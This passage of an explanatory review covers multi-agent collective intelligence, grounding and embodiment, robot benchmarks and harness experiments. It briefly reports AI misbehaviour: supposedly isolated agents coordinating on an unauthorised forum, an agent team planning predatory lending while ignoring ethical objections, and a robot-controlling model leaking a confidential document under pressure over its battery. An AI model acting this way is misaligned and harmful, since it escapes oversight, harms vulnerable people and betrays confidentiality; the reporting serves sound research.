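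But the result can also support using a single agent. If one model can carry out the debate in its own reasoning, it gets at least some of the benefit without separate context windows or losing information in messages. A human committee needs several people because each has a separate brain and different experience, whereas copies of one model have the same weights, and one copy can write every side of the argument.

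Evans and colleagues could reply that one conversation is a very simple society, with no lasting roles or division of labour, and that more complex organisations might do much more. That is possible, but they don't report an experiment in which such an organisation beats a single model with the same budget. Their historical examples also involve people who each had their own lifetime of experience. The closest equivalent would be agents that had worked for months in different places and kept what they learned.

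### Collective intelligence or parallel work

If 20 people each count a different district's votes and someone adds up the totals, they finish sooner than one person would. This is parallel work, because no counter needs to know what the others found and one person could eventually get the same result. A group shows collective intelligence if communication among its members lets it solve problems that no member could solve alone, even with all the group's information and time.

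Agreement among many agents isn't enough to make them a new kind of intelligence. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which agents saw everyone's choice between two meaningless options and then chose again, one at a time. Nobody told them to agree, but most models tended to follow the majority, and small differences could grow until everyone had made the same choice. The researchers estimated that groups of Llama 3 70B agents could reach consensus with up to about 30 members, and groups of GPT-4o agents with up to about 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached consensus even in a group of 1,000, the largest tested.

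The same mathematics describes the atoms in a magnet, which line up without being intelligent. Giordano De Marzo, one of the researchers, says the result shows "a basic ingredient", not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The game had no right answer, so following the majority could do no harm, but on a real problem it could spread a mistake through the whole group.

Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University has proposed an information-theoretic test for *emergent coordination*, meaning coordination that belongs to the group rather than to its individual members. Such tests look for *synergy*, which is information that only the combination provides. The three lights are a pure case because all three together determine the answer, while any two reveal nothing about it. A group in which everyone copies the majority is close to the opposite, because after a while you can predict every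 agent's choice from any one of them. But synergy alone doesn't make a group intelligent, because the pattern may have nothing to do with the task.

Groups of agents can coordinate in ways nobody planned. Infobae reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicating on an unauthorised forum.

A team of agents can also behave differently from a single agent in ways that have little to do with ability. Infobae describes a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS that compared teams with single agents on 12 simulated business and software tasks. When a bank asked for ways to earn more from new loans, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it judged this predatory lending. The team planned a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas. On scales from 0 to 1, the single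 agent scored 0.1 for business results and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

The researchers attribute this mainly to the division of labour. Agents that looked up facts or calculated profits concentrated on their own tasks, and some ignored messages from agents that raised ethical concerns. The gap was much smaller with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The team's plan was a real property of the organisation, but it arose because the agents lost sight of the whole problem, not because they understood it better.

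The clearest benefit of large teams so far is speed. Understanding AI reports that when Anthropic tested teams of Claude Opus 5.5, results improved most when the team grew from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than ten or 30, but the smaller teams caught up given more time. The futurist Naam concludes from experiments like these, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that extra agents solve many problems faster but soon stop helping with harder ones.

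Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes the diminishing returns with a number, $\lambda$, that economists use for human teams. A team of $n$ agents does as much as $n^\lambda$ agents would if working together caused no losses, so $\lambda = 1$ means there are no losses. Ord estimates that $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hundred agents would then work about as fast as 10 to 25 perfectly coordinated ones.

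OpenAI used 10,000 agents for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brown said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and gave most of it to the model. He had no evidence that all 10,000 were necessary, because OpenAI hadn't run the experiment with fewer. Doing so would have been very expensive. A single agent might have reached the same result given much more time, but nobody has tested that either.

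The best evidence that a team of agents can do more than work faster comes from a September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher on some benchmarks even when single agents had plenty of time and resources, and the team completed one task that no single agent did. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress along the way.

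This result comes closer to passing the budget test than any of the others, but it covers only a few examples. A single agent with a full context window might have failed for the reason Anchan and Sen describe, in which case regular compaction could have closed the gap. To show collective intelligence, the researchers would need to test one agent with the team's whole budget, all its information and as many fresh windows as it needed, and also test the same team without messages between its members. If both did worse than the communicating team however large the budget, the exchange between agents would be the most likely explanation.

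## What sensing and acting add

When we call a robot a language model with a body, we combine three additions that can occur separately. *Sensory input* is information such as pictures, sound or force readings. A model that describes the view from a security camera has sensory input but can't change anything. *The power to act* lets a system change its surroundings. The agent that repaired the log-in bug could change the programmer's files, although it received only text. *A body with needs* can run out of energy or be damaged, and the system has to prevent this to keep working.

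Animals have all three, while today's robots mostly have sensors and motors. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) came close to testing a need. They let a robot's battery run low, led the language model controlling it to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for a photograph of a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the photograph, though perhaps only because it didn't recognise the document as confidential. We would learn little about needs even from a clearer result, because the low battery was just one more reading in the model's context window. Hunger affects much more in an animal, including what it learns.

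### From camera image to correction

Sharrock and colleagues used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, and asked it to deliver butter. It works in a loop:

1. The harness gives the model the latest camera image and a map made by the robot, with a grid drawn over it.
2. The model reasons in writing and picks one action, such as driving forward 0.2 metres or going to a point on the map.
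3. The robot's own software plans the path, turns the wheels and avoids obstacles, while the camera takes a picture every second.
4. The harness adds the new pictures and map to the context window, and the model judges whether the movement had the intended effect.

The last step can go wrong. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 wanted a better view of a paper bag. It turned right by 45 degrees, decided it had gone too far, and turned left by 90 degrees twice. It ended up facing 135 degrees from its starting direction and gave up because it was lost.

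Wheels are easy to control, but arms and legs have many joints that need constant adjustment, so most advanced robots use a second network, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), to turn camera images and a short instruction into joint movements. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands per second. A language model that answers without extended reasoning needs 2.5 to 5 seconds per call, so the robot would need 200 to 400 adjustments before each reply arrived. They therefore paused their simulations between calls. Even then, no model got a fallen humanoid robot to stand up, whether it set the forces on the joints directly or wrote a program to set them.

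Google's newest robots divide the work the same way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. A planning model works out the steps, and a VLA moves the body from the feet to the fingertips. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the planner processes continuous video and can plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

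The planner also has to detect when a step is finished. In Google's tests, it found the moment of a key event in a video with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, which could be long enough to overfill a coffee cup. It was worse at estimating progress through a task, placing video frames in the correct fifth of the task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If a step fails, the planner can order another attempt, as a coding agent does after a failed test, but a robot can't undo some mistakes, such as spilling a drink.

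### Can words get their meaning from other words?

The best-known argument that language models need senses comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who described the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads only to more symbols they don't understand. Harnad thought that some words have to be connected to things through the senses, and that other words can then be defined using them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

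The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

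The octopus fails partly because it has read so little. If thousands of earlier messages had described fights with bears, it might give good advice. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice still isn't understanding, since they define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. No test of behaviour could disprove that reply, so tests for a change in kind apply only to the version of the argument that predicts failures.

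The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in his 1991 article "Intelligence without representation", which described robots he had built in layers, each connecting sensors to movement fairly directly. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central model of its surroundings, because it could always look again. Brooks pointed out that evolution spent far longer on perception and movement than on language and reasoning, and concluded that reasoning was probably simple once perception and movement were in place.

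AI has since developed in almost the opposite order. Systems can write proofs but can't yet reliably load a dishwasher. Brooks's layers have partly survived, since robots still use a fast controller for balance below a slower one that decides where to go. His doubts about internal models have held up less well. Berman and colleagues found that the main obstacle for language models steering a four-legged robot was keeping track of where it was. Giving the model the robot's heading in degrees improved every version they tested, while marking the centre of the camera image or adding colours for distance made little difference.

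*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) argues, citing Brooks, that general intelligence has to come from perception, embodiment and grounded reasoning, not from scale alone. The paper reviews earlier work from several fields and doesn't test this claim with a new experiment.

### How models and people rate a flower

If Harnad is right, a model trained only on text should be less accurate about how a flower smells than about whether people like flowers. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words, using the same instructions earlier researchers had given to more than 4,000 people. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images.

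They then asked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agreed with each other. The table counts the combinations of model and feature for which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Kind of feature | Example question | Model matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or movement | How exciting is "flower"? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience "flower" by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
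| Motor | How much do you experience "flower" through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

All six matches on sensory and motor features came from GPT-4. The text-only models had none.

In a second analysis, Xu and colleagues combined all the ratings of one kind (non-sensory, sensory or motor) to calculate how far apart each pair of words was, then compared the models' results with people's. Pasta and roses, for example, both smell strongly, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance are included. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only slightly lower on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, but much lower on motor features. For the two Google models, it was much lower on both.

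Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor motor results. People may rarely write about which part of the body they use, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. Enough text about how people use their bodies would solve only the first problem. The results also don't show that a missing sense always leaves a gap. Earlier studies cited by Xu and colleagues found that people born with little or no sight represent colours much as sighted people do, though these people also have other senses and a body.

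Adding images seemed to help most with features that people associate with sight, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation between features in how much OpenAI's models improved over their text-only predecessors, and about 26% for Google's.

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images. It also came close to human agreement on taste, even though people's ratings of taste and sight are almost unrelated. Better training on text probably explains part of its improvement too. A fair test would train the same model twice, with and without images.

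Newer models have not closed the gap completely. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". When the models rated nouns on 14 features, the best model's correlation with people was about 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. When the models instead listed whatever properties came to mind, none exceeded 0.37, compared with about 0.97 for people. The models produced more word associations and fewer emotions or inner states than people did. Larger models did better at the ratings but not at the free responses.

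So the models seem to know quite well which words people connect with feelings or the senses, but they don't use that knowledge as people do unless someone asks. This differs from human thinking, but it doesn't show that the models reason worse. A system could think about justice without feeling anger and still judge a legal case correctly.

### What watching can't settle

A different argument for acting in the world concerns cause and effect. Suppose a company's records show, for every hour, whether the log-in server was slow (event $A$) and whether many log-ins failed (event $B$):

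| | Many failures | Few failures |
|---|---|---|
| Server slow | 45% of hours | 5% |
| Server fast | 5% | 45% |

A slow server might cause log-in failures because requests time out, or failed log-ins might slow the server because people keep trying again. If the server is slow half the time and the failures follow its state in 90% of hours, the result is exactly this table. The table is the same if the failures come first and the server's speed follows them in 90% of hours, so another million hours of these records wouldn't show which explanation is right.

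An engineer can find out by slowing the server on purpose. Researchers write this as $do(A)$, to distinguish setting $A$ from merely seeing it:

$$P(B \mid A) = 0.9 \quad \text{in both cases},$$

$$P(B \mid do(A)) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } A \text{ causes } B,\\ 0.5 & \text{if } B \text{ causes } A.\end{cases}$$

If the engineer slows the server in ten separate hours, the chance that at least nine of them will have many failed log-ins is 74% if the slow server is the cause, and about 1% if it isn't. If only about half the hours have many failures, the failed log-ins could be slowing the server, or something else, such as a faulty network, could be causing both problems. The engineer could check which by creating failed log-ins and measuring the server's speed.

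Real records often contain more clues, such as which problem began first, and observation alone is sometimes enough. When it isn't, better sensors don't necessarily help. A camera in the server room would only add observations, whereas an agent that works entirely in text could settle the question if it had permission to slow the server. The causal argument therefore supports letting a system act, but not specifically giving it cameras or a body.

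The usual reply is that a model trained passively on text still learns from other people's interventions, because text is full of them. A bug report might state that the failures stopped after someone made the server faster, and scientific papers describe millions of experiments.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn to experiment in this way. They invented small worlds, each with five variables and different causal links between them. An expert program first set each variable to see what else changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. During training, the learner only imitated recordings of the expert and never acted itself.

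In those recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act in new worlds where D was the main influence on E. It tried the variables, discovered the link and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a larger version with ten variables, it also learned to test only the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when the cue marked combinations it had never seen together.

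Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in a language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict text. Given a few examples of experiments with explanations in its context window, the model could apply the strategy to new cases.

These results counter the claim that passive training can't teach a system how to investigate causes. Acting was still necessary, because the learner had to experiment in each new world to find out how it worked. The training was also unusually favourable, with an unlimited supply of recordings of a nearly perfect experimenter. Most human text is messier, and people often leave out failed experiments.

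### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, think that learning from other people's experiments will soon stop being enough. In their view, most of the human data that could improve a strong model is already used up or soon will be, and human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They want agents to produce their own data by acting, with four changes from the usual language model:

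- *Streams.* An agent learns over months or years instead of starting again with each conversation.
- *Grounded actions and observations.* It operates computers, instruments and machines as well as exchanging text with people.
- *Grounded rewards.* It learns from what its actions lead to, such as exam results for a teaching assistant, and not from an expert's opinion of its advice.
- *Planning from experience.* It learns to predict the effects of its own actions and uses those predictions to plan, without necessarily reasoning as people do.

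They illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing predictions against the world. An agent that only imitates people can't do that.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a system can improve beyond its human examples. But a proof checker can tell immediately and with certainty whether a proof is correct. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems trained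 in closed settings such as Go didn't carry over to open-ended problems, where it is often unclear what to reward. A health assistant might wait months to learn whether its advice worked, and by then something else, such as a new job, might also have affected the user's health.

An agent can have "experience" in this sense without a body that has needs. Silver and Sutton list hunger, pain and energy use among possible rewards, but in their examples the agent receives a report of pain that a person feels. The agent's weights don't have to change either, because Silver and Sutton also count adaptation within the context window as learning, though elsewhere Sutton has stressed continual weight updates.

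Berman and colleagues' robot tests show that current models are far from learning in long streams. In one test, a model had to plan a robot's route through an L-shaped corridor from a map, without a camera. Practice runs helped every model, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did well after one example. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. In tests with a robot arm, deleting most of the earlier history usually didn't lower the success rate, which suggests that the models were learning mainly from their last few steps.

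### Robots compared with people

Butter-Bench provides the most direct comparison between language models and people. Sharrock and colleagues had each model attempt six tasks five times. Three people then controlled the same robot through a web page, with the same tools and no earlier knowledge of the tasks or the building. The table gives success rates in percent for the three best models:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
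|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

With 30 runs per model, the averages correspond to 12, 11 and 9 successes, so the order of the models means little. The gap between models and people is much too large to be due to chance. Sharrock and colleagues think Claude's 60% at route planning overstates its ability, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the goal, through walls, and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner after several failed attempts.

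People saw the same pictures and maps, so the robot's sensors must have supplied enough information, but the models lacked the ability to use it. People may have gained that ability from a lifetime of moving around rooms, which would fit Brooks's view, but the experiment can't show where it came from. Specialised training didn't provide it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained to reason about the physical world, averaged 27%, although it may have started from a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

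All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones are better with robots. Ilie, Freeman and Troy describe an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts programmed a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.1 helped one team do much better than the other, but on its own it got stuck connecting to the robot. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement that Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the best team from the year before, though the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

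Most of that progress is in programming, which needs little sensing. When Berman and colleagues had models move a simulated robot arm directly, success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. On ten of those tasks, a movable pointer that reported which object was beneath it and how far away that object was raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. On a real robot dog, no model completed a loop of an office corridor, often because the model couldn't determine whether it had already turned a corner.

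Language models could also supervise a VLA, accepting or changing each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, the VLA did worse with any of these supervisors than alone, because they overruled good moves. But on three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded.

Google's own figures for its July 2026 models vary widely by task. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports 89.6% success at precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper, but only 40% at sealing a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. Google DeepMind (2026) tested how well a smaller vision-language-action model adapts to new robot bodies. With the most practice data, it reached 53.3% on one robot and 75.6% on another, while the previous version reached 6.7% and 33.3%. These figures don't include a comparison with people.

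*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an independent review that predates that release, found robots already delivering food and picking items in warehouses. They were typically three to ten times slower than people, and few demonstrations showed that a skill worked with new objects or in new places. For example, a robot could use a key in two particular locks, but nobody had shown it opening a third. This lack of transfer is a more serious limit than speed by the standard of the learning test.

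### Does sensing help with tasks that need no senses?

None of these experiments shows that sensing improves reasoning about subjects such as algebra or contract law. Some of the evidence suggests that its benefits are mostly limited to sensory concepts. Xu and colleagues found that training on images produced the largest gains on features related to sight. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and others, in which training on images brought models closer to people's judgements of concrete words but hardly helped with abstract ones. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* reports that models trained on images respond to some sensory details, such as colour, that a sentence implies without stating. This is a richer understanding of the sentence's sensory content.

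Even on spatial tasks, words can replace much of what a camera provides. Berman and colleagues replaced the models' images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models evidently get something from the images that the descriptions leave out. But it is mostly information about the scene, and supplying missing facts doesn't count as a new kind of intelligence under the budget test.

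To test for a wider effect, researchers could train two models of the same size with the same amount of computation. One would learn from text alone, and the other from text and a robot's recorded sensor readings and actions. Both would take the same written tests in subjects such as algebra and law. If the model with robot data scored higher, even after the text-only model was trained on better text, that would be strong evidence for Harnad and Brooks's view that the senses support abstract thought. If it scored higher only on questions about shapes, forces and routes, sensing would look more like another source of knowledge.

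Acting seems more likely than sensing to improve abstract reasoning. AlphaProof became better at mathematics by attempting proofs and learning from the results, but it interacted only with a proof checker and had nothing to see or touch.

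## Testing the parts separately and together

Most experiments on agent systems change one part at a time, but the boldest claim about these systems is that their parts do more together than separately. Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, made this claim in 2023, soon after early programs such as AutoGPT began running language models in loops.

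Herd compares a bare language model to a person who speaks fluently but can't pursue goals, remember past events or use their senses. Software can supply each of these abilities, and in people they strengthen one another. If an agent fails to order a hairbrush online and works out that the order form was the problem, it can search its memory for orders from similar websites. If it never found a hairbrush, it can look for times when a hairbrush had a different name. Planning makes the memory search more precise, and the memories improve the next plan. A system could also generate a picture of a possible outcome and inspect it, a simple form of imagination. If Herd is right, improving any part makes the others more useful, so progress compounds.

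Herd's evidence came from human cognition and from watching the early programs, not from controlled experiments. He did not know how well AutoGPT's memory worked, and he expected difficulties that might slow the whole approach. The analogy with human cognition is also weaker than it looks, because a person's memory and planning develop together, while a developer may attach a memory to a model that has never used one. Herd's premise that a model alone had to decide in a single pass, without stopping to think, is now outdated because current models reason at length within one call.

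Three years later, Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, argued that progress in agents will depend as much on the design of the system as on stronger models. Gu writes performance over a long task as

$$P_H = \Phi(R, M, C, S, O, G),$$

where $R$ is the model's reasoning, $M$ the memory, $C$ the selection of what goes into the context window, $S$ the choice of tools and sub-agents, $O$ the loop that coordinates everything, and $G$ the checks on what the agent does. Better models mainly improve $R$, and better harnesses improve the rest. The equation only organises the discussion, since $\Phi$ has no known form.

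Gu's premise that the harness affects performance has good support. Leaderboard results in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) show GPT-5 solving between 33.9% and 49.6% of a set of command-line tasks, depending on the harness. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a 19.4-point gap between the best and worst harness for one model on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, nearly as large as the 22.8-point gap between Claude models in one harness. The teams behind the entries chose their own settings, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also counts the harness among the causes of an agent's behaviour, but notes that much of the research on improving harnesses was still in preprints.

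Gu also compares the designs of three harnesses to answer sceptics who think all harnesses amount to the same loop. For instance, one stores a confidence level with every memory, while the other two judge memories by how the agent uses them. This shows that developers have made different choices, but not that the choices change what an agent can do. Herd's argument requires the parts of a harness to reinforce one another, and even a large effect from the harness as a whole would not show that they do.

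### Four versions of one agent

The direct way to test Herd's claim is a *factorial experiment*, which switches each part on and off in every combination while the model stays the same. With memory and tools, that means four versions of one agent. Suppose they get these results:

| Version | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| Memory only | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| Tools only | 20% | 1 to 4 |
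| Both | 36% | 9 to 16 |

Each part alone adds ten points, so we might expect both to add 20. They add 26, which leaves six points for the combination:

$$(36-10) - (20-10) - (20-10) = 6.$$

But percentage points are not the only reasonable scale. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, because a point is easier to gain in the middle of the range than near 0% or 100%. Memory alone raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, which multiplies them by 2.25, and so do tools. Applying both multiplications to 1/9 gives 9/16, exactly the odds of the agent with both. In logarithms,

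$$\ln\tfrac{9}{16} - \ln\tfrac14 - \ln\tfrac14 + \ln\tfrac19 = 0.$$

On this scale, the combination adds nothing beyond the parts' separate effects. A third way to compare them is by ratio. Each part alone doubles the success rate, and doubling it twice would give 40%, four points more than the agent with both achieves.

The same four numbers can therefore be read as synergy, no interaction or slight interference. A customer who pays for completed tasks may care only about the six extra points. But those points are weak evidence for a claim about how the parts work, because the combination test requires an agent to beat the multiplied rate, and this one doesn't.

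Some results would not depend on the scale. If adding memory alone or tools alone left the agent at 10%, but adding both raised it to 30%, each part would help only when the other was present. No reasonable scale could turn that into two independent gains. Researchers testing for Herd's synergy should look for this pattern, or something close to it.

The versions also need equal budgets, because one harness can cost several times as much to run as another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on difficult command-line tasks in *Finding the Right Fit*. The model solved 60.3% of them at $4.66 per task in one harness and 52.4% at $19.94 per task in another.

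As in the learning test, the tasks must be new to the agent. Adding a version that gets raw records of past attempts instead of written lessons would show whether the lessons themselves matter. The model's training should not favour one version, since a model trained with a memory may do badly without it.

These tests require many runs, partly because detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting a single gain. In the example, about 100 tasks per version would be enough to distinguish memory's ten-point gain from chance, but the six extra points would take about 700. These figures assume different tasks for each version, and using the same tasks throughout would reduce both. The number of versions also grows with the number of parts. Testing every combination of two parts takes four versions, while memory, tools, sensors and multiple agents together take 16, and the five harness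 components in Gu's equation take 32.

### Removing parts from a working agent

To save effort, researchers usually remove one part at a time from a complete system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains the limitation of this method. If a search of past records helps only when a summariser shortens the results, then removing the search measures how much it adds with the summariser present, not how much it would add alone.

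In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) show how misleading such figures can be. They built a harness with three switches and tested it on medical tasks. One switch controlled whether old history was summarised, another controlled a written plan that the agent saw on every turn, and the third determined whether the agent saw all its tools at once or had to search for them.

On 24 tasks in simulated hospital websites, the complete system with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 18% of the time. Turning off the summaries lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points, turning off the plan lowered it by 18, and making the model search for its tools lowered it by 15. These losses add up to 50 points, more than the complete system's 18% success rate, probably because long website tasks needed all three, so removing any one of them lost almost every success. Crediting each part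 with its own loss would count the same successes several times.

Another model, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion weights, succeeded at 44% of the same tasks and lost 39 points without summaries, but the other two switches made no difference to its average. All of these figures are rough because they come from only three runs of 24 tasks, but they suggest that how much a part helps depends on the model. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for memory. Removing a notepad lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score from 17.5% to 13.1%, and Gemini seems to have benefited more than the other model tested there because it used the notepad to plan.

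Hu and colleagues instead added parts to a minimal coding harness, one at a time and then all together. The parts were file tools, compression of older history, a written plan, sub-agents, and instructions the model could load when needed. On tasks that required writing a whole program, the full set raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.37 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.21. File tools and specialised sub-agents helped most reliably, while compression and general-purpose sub-agents sometimes lowered the score.

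This seems to contradict the large benefit of summaries in the medical experiment, but the input limits were very different. Wang and colleagues allowed about 65,000 tokens, and without summaries the history exceeded that limit in most of the website tasks. Hu and colleagues allowed 350,000. Summaries lose details, so they are worth using only if the history would otherwise exceed the limit.

Testing five parts separately and then together can show whether they improve performance by more than the sum of their separate gains, but not which parts interact. A factorial experiment can show that, and *RPMS* (2026) describes one with two parts. An agent did household tasks in a text-based simulation, with or without written rules and with or without memories of earlier tasks. Using Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, it completed 48 of 134 tasks with neither, 68 with the rules and 80 with both.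 Adding memory to the rules raised the success rate by nine percentage points. For the two to reinforce each other even in percentage points, memory alone would have to add less than nine. *RPMS* describes memory's usefulness as conditional, so this may be a small example of the synergy Herd had in mind. But rules and memories are both text in the context window, so the result provides little evidence about combining memory with tools or sensors.

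### One model, two scores on the same day

The most striking difference between harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC puzzles. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's early description of the test, a person should be able to pick up each game in under a minute without needing language or general knowledge. The score depends on how efficiently an agent learns compared with people, so winning after thousands of unnecessary moves earns little.

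People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. When the test launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of ARC Prize's launch paper. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

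Such features could help in these games because the system needs extra moves to rediscover a fact, such as that blue tiles open doors, once it drops out of the context window.

The gap of 37.2 points depends on the harness, because the model was the same. But the adapter combines several features, and we can't tell from two scores which of them mattered. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to work with these features, in which case part of the gap arises because Astra was tested without something it had learned to rely on. We would also need to apply the budget test, to see whether Astra could have closed the gap in the Standard harness with a larger budget.

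The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% has even more possible causes. The March score came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which differs from Astra in size, data and training. Developers also had six months to study the public games and could have trained their models on similar ones.

Which of the two gaps is larger depends on the scale. The rise between March and September is much larger in percentage points (62.2 compared with 37.2), but the gap between harnesses is slightly larger in log-odds (6.4 compared with 5.8), because the adapter removed almost all of the remaining shortfall. The log-odds are only a rough guide, since the scores are not simple success rates, but they show why we can't divide the credit between model and harness by comparing percentage points.

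The March model's score in the September adapter is missing. A score of 1% would mean that the adapter helps only a model that is already good at the games, which would be an interaction between model and harness. A score of 40% would mean that the harness accounts for much more of the result. Claude Opus 4.6 probably couldn't use features built for OpenAI's models, but an older OpenAI model might be able to.

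ARC Prize rightly treats the Standard score of 62.7% as the one to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. For someone who wants to know what the complete system can do, the relevant figure is 99.9%.

### An agent that writes its own tools

In *Continual Harness*, Karten (2026) used the same model throughout a comparison on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Continual Harness lets the model edit its instructions, memory, sub-agents and library of *skills* (small programs it can run again) while it plays. From time to time, and after every lost game or completed level, a model called separately rereads the record of play and corrects all four. The playing model's weights don't change, and the game doesn't restart.

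With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Continual Harness scored 20.54% and cost $774 in total. Hermes, another harness that can save skills and memories, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Hermes completed more levels, 70 compared with 64, but on the levels it completed it used 15.3 times as many actions as people did, compared with 1.48 times as many for Continual Harness.

Different stopping rules explain part of that contrast. Continual Harness stopped a game once it had used more than five times the human number of actions on a level, so its average on completed levels could not exceed five times the human number. Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions. The rule also kept Continual Harness's costs down, but it probably didn't produce the higher score, because stopping early is very unlikely to earn points.

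Karten attributes the advantage mainly to skills and repeated corrections. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions, while only 0.07% of Hermes's tool calls saved a skill or memory. Hermes often wrote a useful program, such as one that searched for a route, and later wrote it again. These records show how the two systems played, but not which parts caused the advantage. A skill for moving a piece might account for most of the actions, while a single correction supplied the rule needed to win the level.

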